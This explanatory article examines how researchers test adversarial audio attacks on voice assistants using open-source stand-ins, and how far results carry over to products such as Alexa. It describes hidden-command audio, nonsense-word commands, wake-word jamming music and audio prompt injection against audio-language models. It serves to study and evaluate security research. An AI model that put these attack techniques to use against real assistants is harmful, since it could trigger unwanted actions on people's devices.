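# Testing attacks on voice assistants with stand-ins built from open-source speech recognizers

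## What is a stand-in voice assistant, and why test attacks on one?

A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri uses software called a speech recognizer to turn a spoken request into text, then acts on the text. Since at least 2015, security researchers have looked for sounds that make a recognizer output words no person in the room would hear, or that stop it from working at all. They can rarely see inside a commercial assistant, so many of them attack a stand-in, a system built from open-source parts that takes the product's place in the experiment. The stand-in is often just one open-source recognizer. It is hard to know how far a result on the stand-in holds for the product.

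### Kaldi and Alexa

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) at Ruhr-Universität Bochum in Germany attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit from Johns Hopkins University. They altered recordings so that Kaldi transcribed them as sentences the researchers had chosen. In a listening test, 22 people transcribed the altered speech about as accurately as the originals, and none of them made out the hidden text.

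The attack succeeded in 98% of cases in the best of several settings. The researchers randomly paired speech clips with target sentences 100 times, excluding only pairings that would have put too many speech sounds into each second. In two of the 100 pairings, Kaldi had still not produced exactly the target sentence after 5,000 rounds of adjustment. With music and the tightest limit on audible noise, nine failed.

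Schönherr and colleagues inferred from a partial reverse engineering of the software on an Amazon Echo speaker that Amazon uses parts of Kaldi. They left attacks on Alexa itself to future work. In its first press release, *Secret messages for Alexa and Co*, Ruhr-Universität Bochum wrote that Kaldi "is believed to be contained in Amazon's Alexa". The German version, *Geheime Botschaften für Alexa und Co* (2018), dated 24 September 2018, also hedges the claim with "vermutlich" (presumably). Thirteen months later, the university's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) dropped the hedge and stated that Kaldi "is integrated in 'Alexa'". By then the attack worked through a loudspeaker, but tests on commercial assistants were still only planned.

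Even if Alexa does use Kaldi, that proves little about how closely the Bochum model resembles it. Kaldi is a toolkit, and two recognizers built with it can share code while differing in everything they learned from data. The Bochum model came from a default training recipe that uses some 80 hours of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud, mostly in clean conditions, and Amazon probably wouldn't have shipped a model trained that way. An Echo's firmware also shows only what runs on the device, while the models that transcribe commands to Alexa run on Amazon's servers.

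Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, directly tested the inference that readers could draw from the press releases by trying the earlier attacks on real assistants. They found the Bochum audio and several other groups' attacks "not effective against Alexa or Siri"; both products still transcribed correctly. The paper describes this check in only two sentences, to explain why Li and colleagues chose a different part of Alexa to attack, and doesn't give the number of clips, the volume or the distance. It also doesn't show why the audio failed. Schönherr and colleagues had designed their clips for a perfect channel and fed them to Kaldi as files, whereas an Echo receives sound through the air of a room. The attack could have failed because of the room, the unfamiliar recognizer, or both.

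### How a recognizer works

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe the usual steps in speech recognition in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems. Software first picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. It then cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long, and computes a few numbers for each frame, called features, that describe which frequencies are strong. A neural network uses the features to compute a probability for each letter in every frame. The last step, decoding, turns these probabilities into words. Decoding is needed because a spoken letter lasts longer than a frame. For the word "lock", the raw output may be something like "llo-ockk", and the decoder has to find the most likely real word.

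Kaldi's network estimates the probabilities of small phonetic units instead of letters. Its decoder uses those probabilities to find the best path through a large graph compiled from a dictionary and a grammar.

Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has altered so that the recognizer's output goes wrong while a human listener notices little or nothing. Call the original recording *x*, the added disturbance *δ*, the recognizer *f* and the text the attacker wants *t*. The general objective, in the form that Abdullah and colleagues give, is to find the *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

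ℓ( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *t* ) + *c* · ‖*δ*‖

The first term is the loss, a number that measures how far the recognizer's output is from *t*. The second is a penalty on the size of the disturbance, and the constant *c* sets the trade-off between keeping the disturbance quiet and getting the recognizer to output *t*. The attacker computes which small change to the audio would lower the loss, makes the change, runs the recognizer again and repeats. Networks are trained the same way, except that training adjusts the network's parameters and leaves the recordings fixed.

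In speech recognition, many different frame-by-frame outputs reduce to the same sentence, so the loss has to account for all of them. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used the loss that such recognizers are trained with. This loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the frame sequences that reduce to *t*, so it falls as the wanted sentence becomes more probable. (They attach their constant to the loss instead of the penalty, so a larger value favours success over quietness.) They attacked Mozilla's open implementation of DeepSpeech, a recognizer that outputs letters directly. For each of 100 recordings they chose ten wrong sentences, and they got DeepSpeech to output the exact sentence every time. On average the disturbance was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person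 talking.

### Terms and measures

Both of these attacks were targeted, meaning the output had to be a particular text. An untargeted attack only has to make the system wrong or unresponsive, so the attacker reverses the loss to push the output away from the correct text. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on transcription were mostly uninteresting, because a misspelled word does little for an attacker. But untargeted attacks can be useful for silencing a device. Li and colleagues used one to keep Alexa from reacting to its wake word, the word that makes a device start listening for a command.

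Both attacks were also white-box, meaning the attacker had the model's internal parameters and could calculate the effect of every change. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at most send in audio and see the output. Abdullah and colleagues call white-box access the attacker's best case. They also distinguish digital tests, which pass audio to the system as a file, from over-the-air tests, which play it through a loudspeaker to a microphone. They consider attacks that work over the air much stronger.

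Papers on these attacks often report word error rate, which can mislead because its meaning depends on which text the transcript is compared with. The rate is the number of words the transcript substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct text, ordinarily the words actually spoken. Insertions can push it past 100%. Schönherr and colleagues compared Kaldi's output with the sentence they wanted to plant, so a low rate in their results means that the attack worked. At their strictest noise limit, the rate for speech was 138%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests an untargeted attack and compares the output with the words actually spoken, so a high rate there means that the attack worked.

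Signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the original audio to that of the disturbance, in decibels. A higher ratio means less added noise, and at 20 decibels the original has 100 times the energy of the disturbance. The Bochum clips averaged between about 16 and 22 decibels, depending on the setting, while *Decoding Deception* (2025) reports 35. The ratio doesn't account for how some sounds mask others in human hearing, so Schönherr and colleagues did not rely on it to measure what people notice.

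"Success rate" needs a similar check. Suppose researchers make five clips for each of ten commands, and only one of the five works for each command. The success rate is 20% per sample, which counts clips, but 100% per command, which counts commands with at least one working clip.

### Two jobs for an open model

Researchers can prepare attack audio on an open recognizer, because they can read its parameters, and then try the finished audio on a different system, the target. A model used this way is called a surrogate. The attack depends on transfer, meaning that audio prepared for one model also works on another. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, for example, the attacker has full access to a public surrogate and none to the target, which is not used until the audio is finished.

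An open recognizer also serves as a stand-in when it is itself the target of the attack. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used Wav2Vec, an open recognizer, to prepare audio, played each clip ten times over a small portable speaker, recorded it with a laptop and gave the recordings back to Wav2Vec. The sound crossed a room, but the test did not include a voice assistant. A commercial product would have added at least a wake word and, in some cases, speaker verification, a check that the voice belongs to an enrolled user.

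The same model can do both jobs. Li and colleagues rebuilt Alexa's wake-word detector from Amazon's publications, attacked the copy, and then played the audio to a real Echo, so they have results for both the copy and the product. A study that tests only a stand-in has no result for a product, and any claim about one is an inference. *Decoding Deception* makes this inference in its abstract, which states that weaknesses of an open-source model "have practical security implications". That may be right, but a success rate applies to the exact system tested, and even details that look minor can change it. For example, Carlini and Wagner made a second, quieter version of their attack that was sure to work only with DeepSpeech's simpler decoding method. With the more thorough method on the same network, the transcripts often came close to the target sentence without matching it.

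Papers name stand-ins inconsistently. Abdullah and colleagues use "surrogate" for a model that the attacker trains on the target's answers to queries, but the public surrogate in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* needs no contact with the target. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, uses "substitute" for a model built from queries. Li and colleagues call their copy of the wake-word detector an "emulated" model. A reader can't tell from any of these names whether the model was used to create the attack, was the system attacked, or both, and so has to check which system produced the transcripts used to calculate the success rate.

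### Why not test the product?

The most obvious reason to use a stand-in is that the objective above requires the recognizer's parameters, which companies treat as trade secrets. An attacker without them can try to estimate the effect of each change by sending in many slightly different recordings, but this is slow and expensive. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports that an accurate estimate takes 1,000 queries or more, and that providers restrict heavy use by a single customer. It lists no programming interface for Siri or Samsung's Bixby. Most proprietary systems charge for each query, as Abdullah and colleagues point out, and a large number of queries may alert the defender.

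A local copy removes these limits. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 rounds for each of their 1,000 pairings, or as many as five million passes through DeepSpeech. Schönherr and colleagues needed less than two minutes on a desktop processor to run 500 rounds on a ten-second clip. Nobody could work at this scale and speed through a microphone, one spoken request at a time. A laboratory without an Echo, or with the wrong model, can still run these tests on a copy.

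Products also change without notice. Li and colleagues, citing a 2019 keynote on Alexa, report that the teams behind commercial assistants retrain their server-side recognizers very frequently, and the wake-word detectors on the devices much less often. An attack may therefore fail because it is weak or because the company has replaced the model. Schönherr and colleagues could assume that their recognizer stayed the same throughout because it was their own. Another group can download the same toolkit, follow the same recipe and check the result years later, but can't go back and test an old version of Alexa.

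Researchers can also modify a stand-in. The Bochum group wanted to know whether a recognizer would be safer if it discarded the sounds that people cannot hear, as MP3 compression does. Thorsten Eisenhofer put an MP3 encoder in front of Kaldi, and Ruhr-Universität Bochum reported that the hidden messages then worked only if the attacker made them loud enough to hear. No outsider could have made that change to Alexa. An experiment on a private copy also puts no load on a live service and cannot set off a stranger's speaker or place an order on a real account.

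These are good reasons to run a stand-in study, but several of them, most obviously the retraining, are also reasons to expect the product to behave differently from the stand-in.

### How common is the practice?

Wang and colleagues list 30 attacks on recognizers and name the target model of each. Sorted by target, the list comes out as follows.

| Target listed | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| DeepSpeech or its successor DeepSpeech2 only | 11 |
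| Kaldi only | 3 |
| One other research model | 7 |
| Commercial products or services | 5 |
| Several models | 4 |

Of the 30 entries, 14 name only DeepSpeech or Kaldi, and 21 in total name a single research model. Three of the seven in the third row are keyword spotters, small models that recognize a short, fixed list of words. Of the five commercial entries, two cover Google Now, one covers Alexa, and the other two each cover four commercial systems.

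The survey's table lists a selection of attacks, with one line for each, so it leaves things out. For instance, it gives Kaldi as the only target of an attack called CommanderSong but names transfer as the method, which implies that a second system was involved. The share of work never tested on a product may therefore be somewhat lower than the table suggests. Still, an earlier tally also suggests that the share is large. Abdullah and colleagues classified 18 attacks on recognizers and speaker-identification systems by what the attacker knew and how the audio reached the model. Nine required white-box access, and in seven of those the audio went in only as a file.

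## How is a stand-in built, and what does it leave out?

A test that feeds a file to DeepSpeech covers only one stage of a voice assistant, the recognizer that turns speech into text. When someone asks a smart speaker to unlock a door, the sound first crosses the room to the microphones. The device cleans it up, checks it for the wake word, and may then check whose voice it is. Other software finds where the speech starts and stops, the recognizer turns it into text, and an interpreter matches the text to something the assistant can do. Then the assistant acts, usually with a spoken reply and sometimes only after asking for confirmation. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar breakdown to sort attacks by the stage they exploit.

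Open software and hardware can now fill nearly all of these stages. The open-source home-automation project Home Assistant has a voice assistant, Assist, that is a nearly complete example. Home Assistant's *Bring choice to voice* describes the Voice Preview Edition, a $69 smart speaker for Assist with open firmware. The circuit-board files are also public, according to Home Assistant's *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025), so a laboratory can rebuild or alter the device. The project remains active. Home Assistant's *2026.5* (2026) mentions that Nabu Casa, which makes the speaker, is working on a new device.

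### Before the recognizer

The Voice Preview Edition has two microphones and an audio chip that cancels echo, removes steady noise and adjusts the volume automatically. A bare recognizer that reads files has none of this, which usually makes an attack look easier than it is. Echoes and background noise can ruin a finely adjusted disturbance, and noise removal may take out part of it. Automatic volume control could instead help an attack by amplifying a clip that would otherwise be too faint. Some attacks depend on the microphone itself, so a test on files can't reveal them. Chen and colleagues cite work in which attackers used laser light to inject commands.

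Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) describes two open wake-word detectors. openWakeWord runs on the home server, so the speaker has to stream audio to it continuously, while microWakeWord runs on the speaker. PyPI's *livekit-wakeword* describes a newer library that works with openWakeWord's models and trains detectors for new phrases on synthetic speech. A researcher could use it to make a detector for "Alexa", but that detector wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes as Amazon's. Open assistants on Android phones may soon get the same always-on detection as Google's own. Home Assistant reports that a European Commission decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to open that detection to all assistants.

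Leaving out the wake-word detector makes a hidden command look easier, since a real attacker has to wake the device first. The difference is small if the attacker can play the ordinary wake word aloud, but an attacker who has to hide it from people in the room needs a second successful attack. Leaving out the detector makes an attack meant to silence the device look harder, because a recognizer alone has no single phrase that, if missed, keeps the whole assistant silent. Li and colleagues copied Alexa's detector because it has this weakness.

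Assist has no stage for speaker verification, so a researcher who wants one has to add it. Home Assistant's developer page *Assist pipelines* lists only four stages: wake word, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of sound monitoring in assisted living, uses a suitable open model, ECAPA-TDNN from the SpeechBrain toolkit. The model converts a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The researchers average the embeddings of five recordings of each speaker and measure how similar a new recording's embedding is to that average.

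A product would accept the speaker if the similarity passed some threshold. The study reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, so its result doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. The builder of a stand-in assistant has to set one and can only guess at the vendor's.

If a stand-in's builders guess too strict a threshold for matching the user's voice, the stand-in could be harder to fool than the product. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024) explains that assistants don't require a strict match, partly because rooms are noisy and people speak from different distances. The researchers synthesized commands in a user's voice from 30 seconds of unrelated speech, and half of the commands activated the assistant. *Towards Vulnerability Analysis of Voice-Driven Interfaces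 and Countermeasures for Replay* (2019) found that Google Home checked the voice only on the wake word. After a recording of the male owner saying "OK Google", a female voice asked "Who am I?", and the device answered with the owner's name. A stand-in without speaker verification therefore overstates an attack's success only to the extent that the product enforces the check, and neither study found much enforcement.

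Speech detection, the last step before recognition, is easier to add to a stand-in. Abdullah and colleagues give G.729, a published telephone standard, as one method. Such detectors apply a threshold, so a real assistant may discard a faint clip that a recognizer alone would transcribe. Leaving out speech detection can also distort the measurements, because Whisper, an open recognizer from OpenAI, sometimes outputs words when nobody has spoken. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* allows for this by running Whisper on background sound alone and counting how many of the "correct" words it matches by chance.

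### After the recognizer

Leaving out the interpreter often makes an attack look harder than it is. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly, as did Schönherr and colleagues, but an assistant can act on something close to it. According to Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* (2025), Assist compares the text with templates such as "turn off lights in the {area}", and since September 2025 a "fuzzy matcher", so far only for English, has handled extra words and other phrasings. Users can also hand the text to a large language model. Leaving out the interpreter can also make an attack look easier than it is, because a perfectly transcribed sentence does nothing if it fits no command.

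Some attacks target the assistant's interpreter. In the doctoral thesis *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, Bispham (2020) hid commands to Alexa in utterances that seem to people to mean something else. A stand-in with only a speech recognizer could transcribe such an utterance correctly and fail to reveal the attack.

Most of Assist's confirmations come after the action. It says "Turned on the lights", or just beeps if everything happened in the same area as the speaker. This doesn't stop an attack, but it may alert the victim, and a listening test that plays people only the attack audio will miss that. A question before the action makes an attack harder because the attacker must also supply the answer. Assist has a feature for asking such questions, for example whether to close the garage door. The builder also has to connect something for Assist to control, such as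 a lamp. A bare recognizer controls nothing, so a correct transcript counts as a success even where the product would have asked a question or refused.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose an attack passes the recognizer 90% of the time, the wake-word detector 30% and speaker verification 50%. (These numbers are invented.) If the stages are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, the attack passes all three with probability

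0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135

or 13.5%. A study of the recognizer alone would have reported 90%.

Without independence, the calculation needs different numbers. Write *W*, *V* and *R* for passing the wake-word detector, speaker verification and the recognizer. Then

P(*W* and *V* and *R*) = P(*W*) × P(*V* | *W*) × P(*R* | *W* and *V*)

where the vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the pass rate at speaker verification among clips that have already woken the device, which may be nowhere near 50%. The three separate rates leave the answer wide open. It is 30% if every clip that passes the detector also passes the other two stages, and zero if none of those clips passes speaker verification.

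The stages' results are probably somewhat dependent, because all the stages receive the same sound. A clip that is too quiet or has too much echo will tend to fail at each of them, which pushes the combined rate above 13.5%. Google Home's design in 2019 linked two stages even more closely. An attacker with a good recording of the owner's wake word could pass both the detector and the speaker check almost every time, so the combined rate would be close to the recognizer's 90%. A trade-off between stages would instead lower the rate. For example, a stronger disturbance might help force the wanted text but make the voice sound less like the owner's.

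With an assembled assistant, a researcher can measure the combined rate directly and see where clips fail. Assist can start and end a run at a chosen stage. It can also save the audio that reached each stage, according to Home Assistant's *Assist pipeline*, but it saves wake-word audio only when the server detects the wake word. A researcher can then tell whether a failed clip never woke the assistant or woke it but was transcribed incorrectly.

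### The open recognizers

Most attack studies have used one of a few recognizers. The oldest is Carnegie Mellon University's CMU Sphinx, which has a lightweight version called PocketSphinx. In PyPI's *PocketSphinx 5.0.4*, its maintainer, David Huggins-Daines, writes that active development "has largely ceased" and that the software is now "very, very far from the state of the art". Releases continue because people still use it, and Debian's *News for package pocketsphinx* lists version 5.1.1 as arriving in June 2026.

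Development of Kaldi has also slowed. The *kaldi-asr/kaldi* page on Good First Issue, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to 22 September 2025. The project poster *Next Generation Tools for Spoken Language Science & Technology* presents a newer family of tools (k2, Lhotse, Icefall and Sherpa) that keeps Kaldi's style of reproducible training recipes but uses the machine-learning library PyTorch.

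Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* describes the speech recognizer as discontinued, and Mozilla made the code read-only on 19 June 2025. Other groups can still use the old code to repeat the many attacks on DeepSpeech, but it is a poor guide to what a company would put in a product now.

Whisper is the most common choice for Home Assistant users who want full speech recognition at home. Unlike DeepSpeech, which computes letter probabilities for every frame of audio, Whisper generates its transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces an end marker. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that exploit this marker. A short sound at the start of a recording can make Whisper stop early, and the same sound can work on many recordings. DeepSpeech has no end marker, and a commercial recognizer may not have one either. A stand-in can therefore leave out a commercial system's defences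 and also add weaknesses that the system doesn't have.

Home Assistant's other local option, Speech-to-Phrase, builds a small recognizer for each household that can output only preset home-control sentences. An attacker couldn't make it produce arbitrary text, but the limit could help some attacks, because there would be fewer wrong sentences it could match to a sound only roughly like "turn on the kitchen light". Home Assistant Cloud, the paid alternative, uses Microsoft Azure to process speech. A stand-in that relies on it doesn't give access to the speech recognizer's parameters, which a white-box attack needs.

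Audio-language models take in sound and generate a reply, so a single network replaces both the recognizer and the interpreter. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) uses an open model, Qwen2-Audio, in place of an assistant. The researchers played their attack audio through a Chromebook's speaker, recorded it and fed the recording to the model. The attack worked only when they had artificially varied the audio while preparing it. In the paper's scenario, an assistant wakes up and obeys "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The experiment had no wake-word detector or payment system, so it shows that sound from a loudspeaker can steer the model's text, but not that an assistant would wake up or send money.

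The labels in this newer work need to be read as carefully as the word "surrogate". *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) lists Phi-4-Multimodal and two Voxtral models as "commercial voice agents". A developer could build an assistant around any of the three, but none comes with a microphone or a wake word.

### Whole assistants from open parts

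The parts of a stand-in have been available for years, but attack researchers have seldom put them together. Every target in Wang and colleagues' list is either a model or a commercial product. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* runs Whisper and a speaker model in parallel on the same recordings, so a clip that fails the speaker check still reaches Whisper. *Implementation and Applications of WakeWords Integrated with Speaker Recognition* (2024) joins two stages and treats the wake word as a first layer of security, but an assistant needs much more than two stages.

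For *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) built a stand-in that looks more like the product, a mock smart speaker that people used for shopping tasks. Hidden experimenters ran it because the study was about how people react when an assistant makes mistakes and then apologizes or offers compensation. Since the experimenters did the software's job, the mock speaker can't be used to test attacks on the software.

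Assembled assistants are probably scarce partly because they take much more work to build than a bare recognizer and still don't reproduce Alexa. Testing on one can show that an attack still works when it is played in a room to a system with a wake-word detector, but not that it would work with Amazon's detector.

### From the bare recognizer to the device

The table lists the main options, roughly from the least like a commercial assistant to the assistant itself.

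| What the researcher tests | Recognizer | Wake-word detector | Sound through the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recognizer | Open | None | Optional |
| Assembled pipeline | Open | Open | Optional |
| Rebuilt component | Copy, if this is the part rebuilt | Copy, if this is the part rebuilt | Optional |
| Vendor's developer kit | Vendor's | Vendor's, in some modes | Optional, with the researcher's microphone |
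| Vendor's cloud service | Vendor's, but perhaps another model | None | Not part of the service |
| Device | Vendor's | Vendor's | Yes |

The middle of this order is debatable. A developer kit can run more of the assistant than a cloud transcription service, which only returns text. But the cloud service is itself a commercial product, and if a company uses it to transcribe phone calls, a test on the service is a test of a system in actual use. The service is still a stand-in for a smart speaker, because the vendor may use a different model in its speakers and testing the service leaves out the room and the microphone.

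### Google Assistant in a virtual machine

Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, used Google's developer kit to test parts of the assistant separately. They installed the kit on Ubuntu Linux in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Their attack needed no access to the recognizer's parameters. They replaced the opening consonants of commands to make rhyming nonsense, such as "hurn zof yight" for "turn off light", and had a speech synthesizer read it aloud. Of 17 listeners with valid results, three recognized "turn on light" in one clip, and nobody recognized any other command or the wake word.

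The kit offered two ways to run the Assistant. The Google Assistant Service started with a key press instead of a wake word and accepted audio files or microphone input. The Google Assistant Library started only on the wake word and accepted only microphone input. The Service's log shows it connecting to Google's servers, so Google's software processed the requests even though the Service ran on the researchers' computer.

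Bispham and colleagues first gave the Service imitation wake words and imitation commands separately, as files, until they had 15 wake words that worked and three versions of each of five commands. Finding the 15 commands took around 2,000 tests. One of them, "smots kai spaim", got the Assistant to give the user's name, so the Assistant evidently did not require the user's voice for that request. The Assistant also acted on inexact transcripts. For example, it turned off a light after transcribing "turns off the light", which an exact-match count would have scored as a failure.

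They then joined every wake word to every command, which made 225 clips, and played these from a phone to the Library through a USB microphone. Four of the clips (1.8%) worked. The researchers reproduced the file results, but a clip that had worked over the air did not necessarily work again.

Since both halves of every clip had worked as files, simple multiplication would give 225 successes. The loudspeaker, the air and the microphone may explain the drop, but the researchers also switched synthesizers, from eSpeak for the files to Amazon Polly for the joined clips, and the clips now had to get past a wake-word detector. The Service didn't require one, so in the file tests a sound counted as a successful wake word if Google's recognizer transcribed it as "hey Google".

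All four successful clips begin with the same imitation wake word, "tay dooble". Four of the 15 clips with that opening worked, but none of the 210 clips with the other 14 openings did. This suggests that most clips failed because the detector rejected the imitation wake word, and that the recognizer was more lenient, although four successes that the researchers couldn't reliably repeat are weak evidence. The kit could have settled the question, because the Service also accepted a microphone. The researchers could have played it the Polly versions of the commands over the air, with no wake word, and counted how many still worked.

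## Can a rebuilt component behave like the product under attack?

In the Google Assistant experiment, the wake-word detector probably rejected most of the imitation wake words. Li and colleagues had the opposite aim, to make Alexa's wake-word detector miss the real wake word. They tried to jam it with music prepared on their copy of the detector, and tested the music on both the copy and a real Echo.

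### Building the copy

Amazon's researchers published several designs for wake-word detectors between 2016 and 2018. Li and colleagues followed the most recent one they knew of, from *Time-Delayed Bottleneck Highway Networks Using A DFT Feature for Keyword Spotting* (Guo, Kumatani and colleagues, 2018). The first part of the network extracts features from the sound and compresses them. The second part processes the compressed features of neighbouring frames together to detect the six speech sounds of "Alexa". Guo and colleagues report that the design missed significantly fewer wake words than an earlier type of network over a range of false-alarm rates. This research result doesn't establish which network the Echo in Li's experiment was running.

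A published design doesn't include the learned parameters, so Li and colleagues had to train the network themselves. They first trained it on large collections of general speech, including telephone conversations, then adapted it to the wake word with a much smaller set. Ten people each said "Alexa" ten times, and the researchers expanded these 100 recordings to 2,000 by changing their speed, tempo and volume. They then mixed the recordings with other speech in ten-second clips. They kept altered versions of the same recording from appearing in both the training and the test data, but this alone wouldn't prevent the same person's voice from appearing in both.

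Commercial detectors learn from far more speech. *Towards Data-efficient Modeling for Wake Word Spotting* (2020), which uses "Amazon" as its wake word, describes a "production-grade" baseline trained on 375 hours of speech from devices in real use and a test set more than 300 hours long. Li and colleagues blamed a lack of training data for the remaining difference between their copy and Alexa.

Li and colleagues called the attack "gray-box", meaning that the attacker knows something about the target but doesn't have its parameters. They had called it a black-box attack in the submitted paper. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the method relied heavily on Amazon's own publications and suggested "gray box" instead. In a footnote to the final version, they explained that the gradients of the real Alexa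 model should resemble those of the published models. A gradient describes how each small change to the audio would raise or lower the loss. If two models have similar gradients, a change that raises the loss of one should usually raise the loss of the other. Li and colleagues expected this similarity because the architectures were alike, but they had no way to measure Alexa's gradients.

### The scores

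A detector can miss a wake word or wake up without one. Precision (*P*) is the share of its wake-ups that were correct. Recall (*R*) is the share of the real wake words that it caught. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Li and colleagues chose it because they considered misses and false alarms equally damaging.

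For the attack, the researchers synthesized a sequence of guitar-like notes and adjusted their pitch and volume to raise the copy's loss. While doing so, they also simulated the echoes of different rooms, and the music lost its effect when they left that step out.

The next table gives their results. The last column shows F1 recomputed from the published precision and recall. The file tests used 4,000 samples and the over-the-air tests used 100 each.

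| System and test | Precision | Recall | F1, published | F1, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, files, no attack | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Copy, over the air, no attack | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Alexa, over the air, no attack | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Copy, files, attack | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.117 | 0.123 |
| Copy, over the air, attack | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
| Alexa, over the air, attack | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.105 |

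Over the air, the published F1 scores for the copy and Alexa under attack are both 0.110. Recomputed from the published precision and recall, they are 0.103 for the copy and 0.105 for Alexa, so the exact match is partly a result of how the scores were reported. Rounding could just about explain Alexa's published score but not the copy's, because the highest precision and recall that round to the copy's 0.12 and 0.09 give an F1 of only 0.108. The discrepancy is small, though, and the recomputed scores are still closer than anyone should expect from 100 trials, where one more detected wake word would change either score by more than the gap between them.

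The low precision is harder to explain. At 0.11, Alexa would have woken up wrongly about eight times for each correct wake-up, yet Li and colleagues write that false positives were "relatively uncommon". They don't explain how they counted false wake-ups on the Echo. Recall is safer to compare, and it is the measure that matters for an attack meant to silence a device. It fell from 0.91 to 0.09 on the copy and from 0.92 to 0.10 on Alexa.

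### Loudness, distance and timing

Li and colleagues then tested Alexa under different conditions. Two testers, a man and a woman, said the wake word at about 70 dBA (decibels weighted to reflect human hearing) while a laptop played the music at 40 to 70 dBA. The researchers also tried two other sets of speakers but reported the laptop's results because they were the best. They ran ten trials at each setting. The table combines the nine pairings of the tester's distance and angle, so each cell shows how often Alexa answered in 90 trials.

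| Loudness of the music | Music 1.4 m from the Echo | 1.9 m | 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 60 dBA | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 50 dBA | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| 40 dBA | 33 | 35 | 39 |

The attack worked less well when the music was quieter or farther away. At 40 dBA, Alexa answered three to five times in ten, and Li and colleagues found the attack ineffective below that level. Over all 1,080 trials, Alexa answered 216 times, or 20%, which is twice the recall in the main comparison. Li and colleagues don't state which loudness and distance they used for the main comparison. The 60 dBA trials average exactly 10%, like the main result, but the 40 dBA trials average 40%, so how closely Alexa matches the copy depends on the test setting.

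Timing mattered even more. With the music at 70 dBA and 2.3 metres away, Alexa never answered in 90 trials when the music began a second before the wake word, and answered four times when the music played continuously. When the music began a second after the wake word, Alexa answered all 90 times, presumably because it had already detected the word.

The controls are the best part of the study. At the same loudness and distance, Alexa answered 14 times out of 90 over the attack music, compared with 89 over popular guitar music from YouTube, 89 over random music from the researchers' synthesizer, and 86 over random single notes. The synthesized control, which a NeurIPS reviewer had asked for, shows that a plucked-string sound at that volume is not enough to jam the device.

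Makers of these detectors already work on the problem of ordinary music. *Data Augmentation for Robust Keyword Spotting under Playback Interference* (2018) explains that echo cancellation, which subtracts the sound a device is playing, works less well when the sound comes from an external Bluetooth speaker, because the device has no well-timed record of what to subtract. Li's laptop was also a separate source, so the Echo couldn't have removed the music this way, and its detector had to handle the mixture of speech and music. The detector worked well with every kind of music except the music prepared on the copy.

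### Why the copy may have been good enough

This was a favourable case for a rebuilt component. Amazon had published an architecture, and the detector makes only a yes-or-no decision. The attack was also untargeted, so it could succeed by disturbing any of the sounds in "Alexa" enough for the detector to miss the word, and the copy and the product didn't have to fail in the same way. An attack that makes a recognizer transcribe a chosen sentence has to produce the same wrong words in both systems, so the copy has to resemble the product much more closely.

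The similar scores under attack are also limited evidence that the copy behaves like Alexa, because both are near the bottom of the scale. Two quite different detectors would get nearly equal scores if the interference were strong enough to stop both. Tests in which the attack only partly succeeds would be more informative. A faithful copy should catch about 40% of the wake words at 40 dBA, as Alexa did, and its detection should recover at about the same rate as Alexa's when the music is moved away. Li and colleagues report the loudness, distance and timing tests, and the controls, only for Alexa.

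The study also used only one model to prepare the music. If a second piece, prepared on a detector with a different architecture, had failed on the Echo, that would have suggested that copying Amazon's design mattered. If it had worked, the first piece's success would be weak evidence that the copy was faithful. Without that comparison, the study shows that this copy was good enough to find a working attack, but the explanation based on similar gradients remains a guess.

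*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental wake-ups, reports that vendors have added a second check of the wake word in the cloud to limit the consequences of false wake-ups. The copy also leaves out this check. The omission hardly matters for Li's attack, because a device sends nothing to the cloud if its own detector misses the word. It would matter a lot for an attack that tries to wake the device, since a sound that fools the local detector could still fail the second check.

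### What ordinary accuracy can validate

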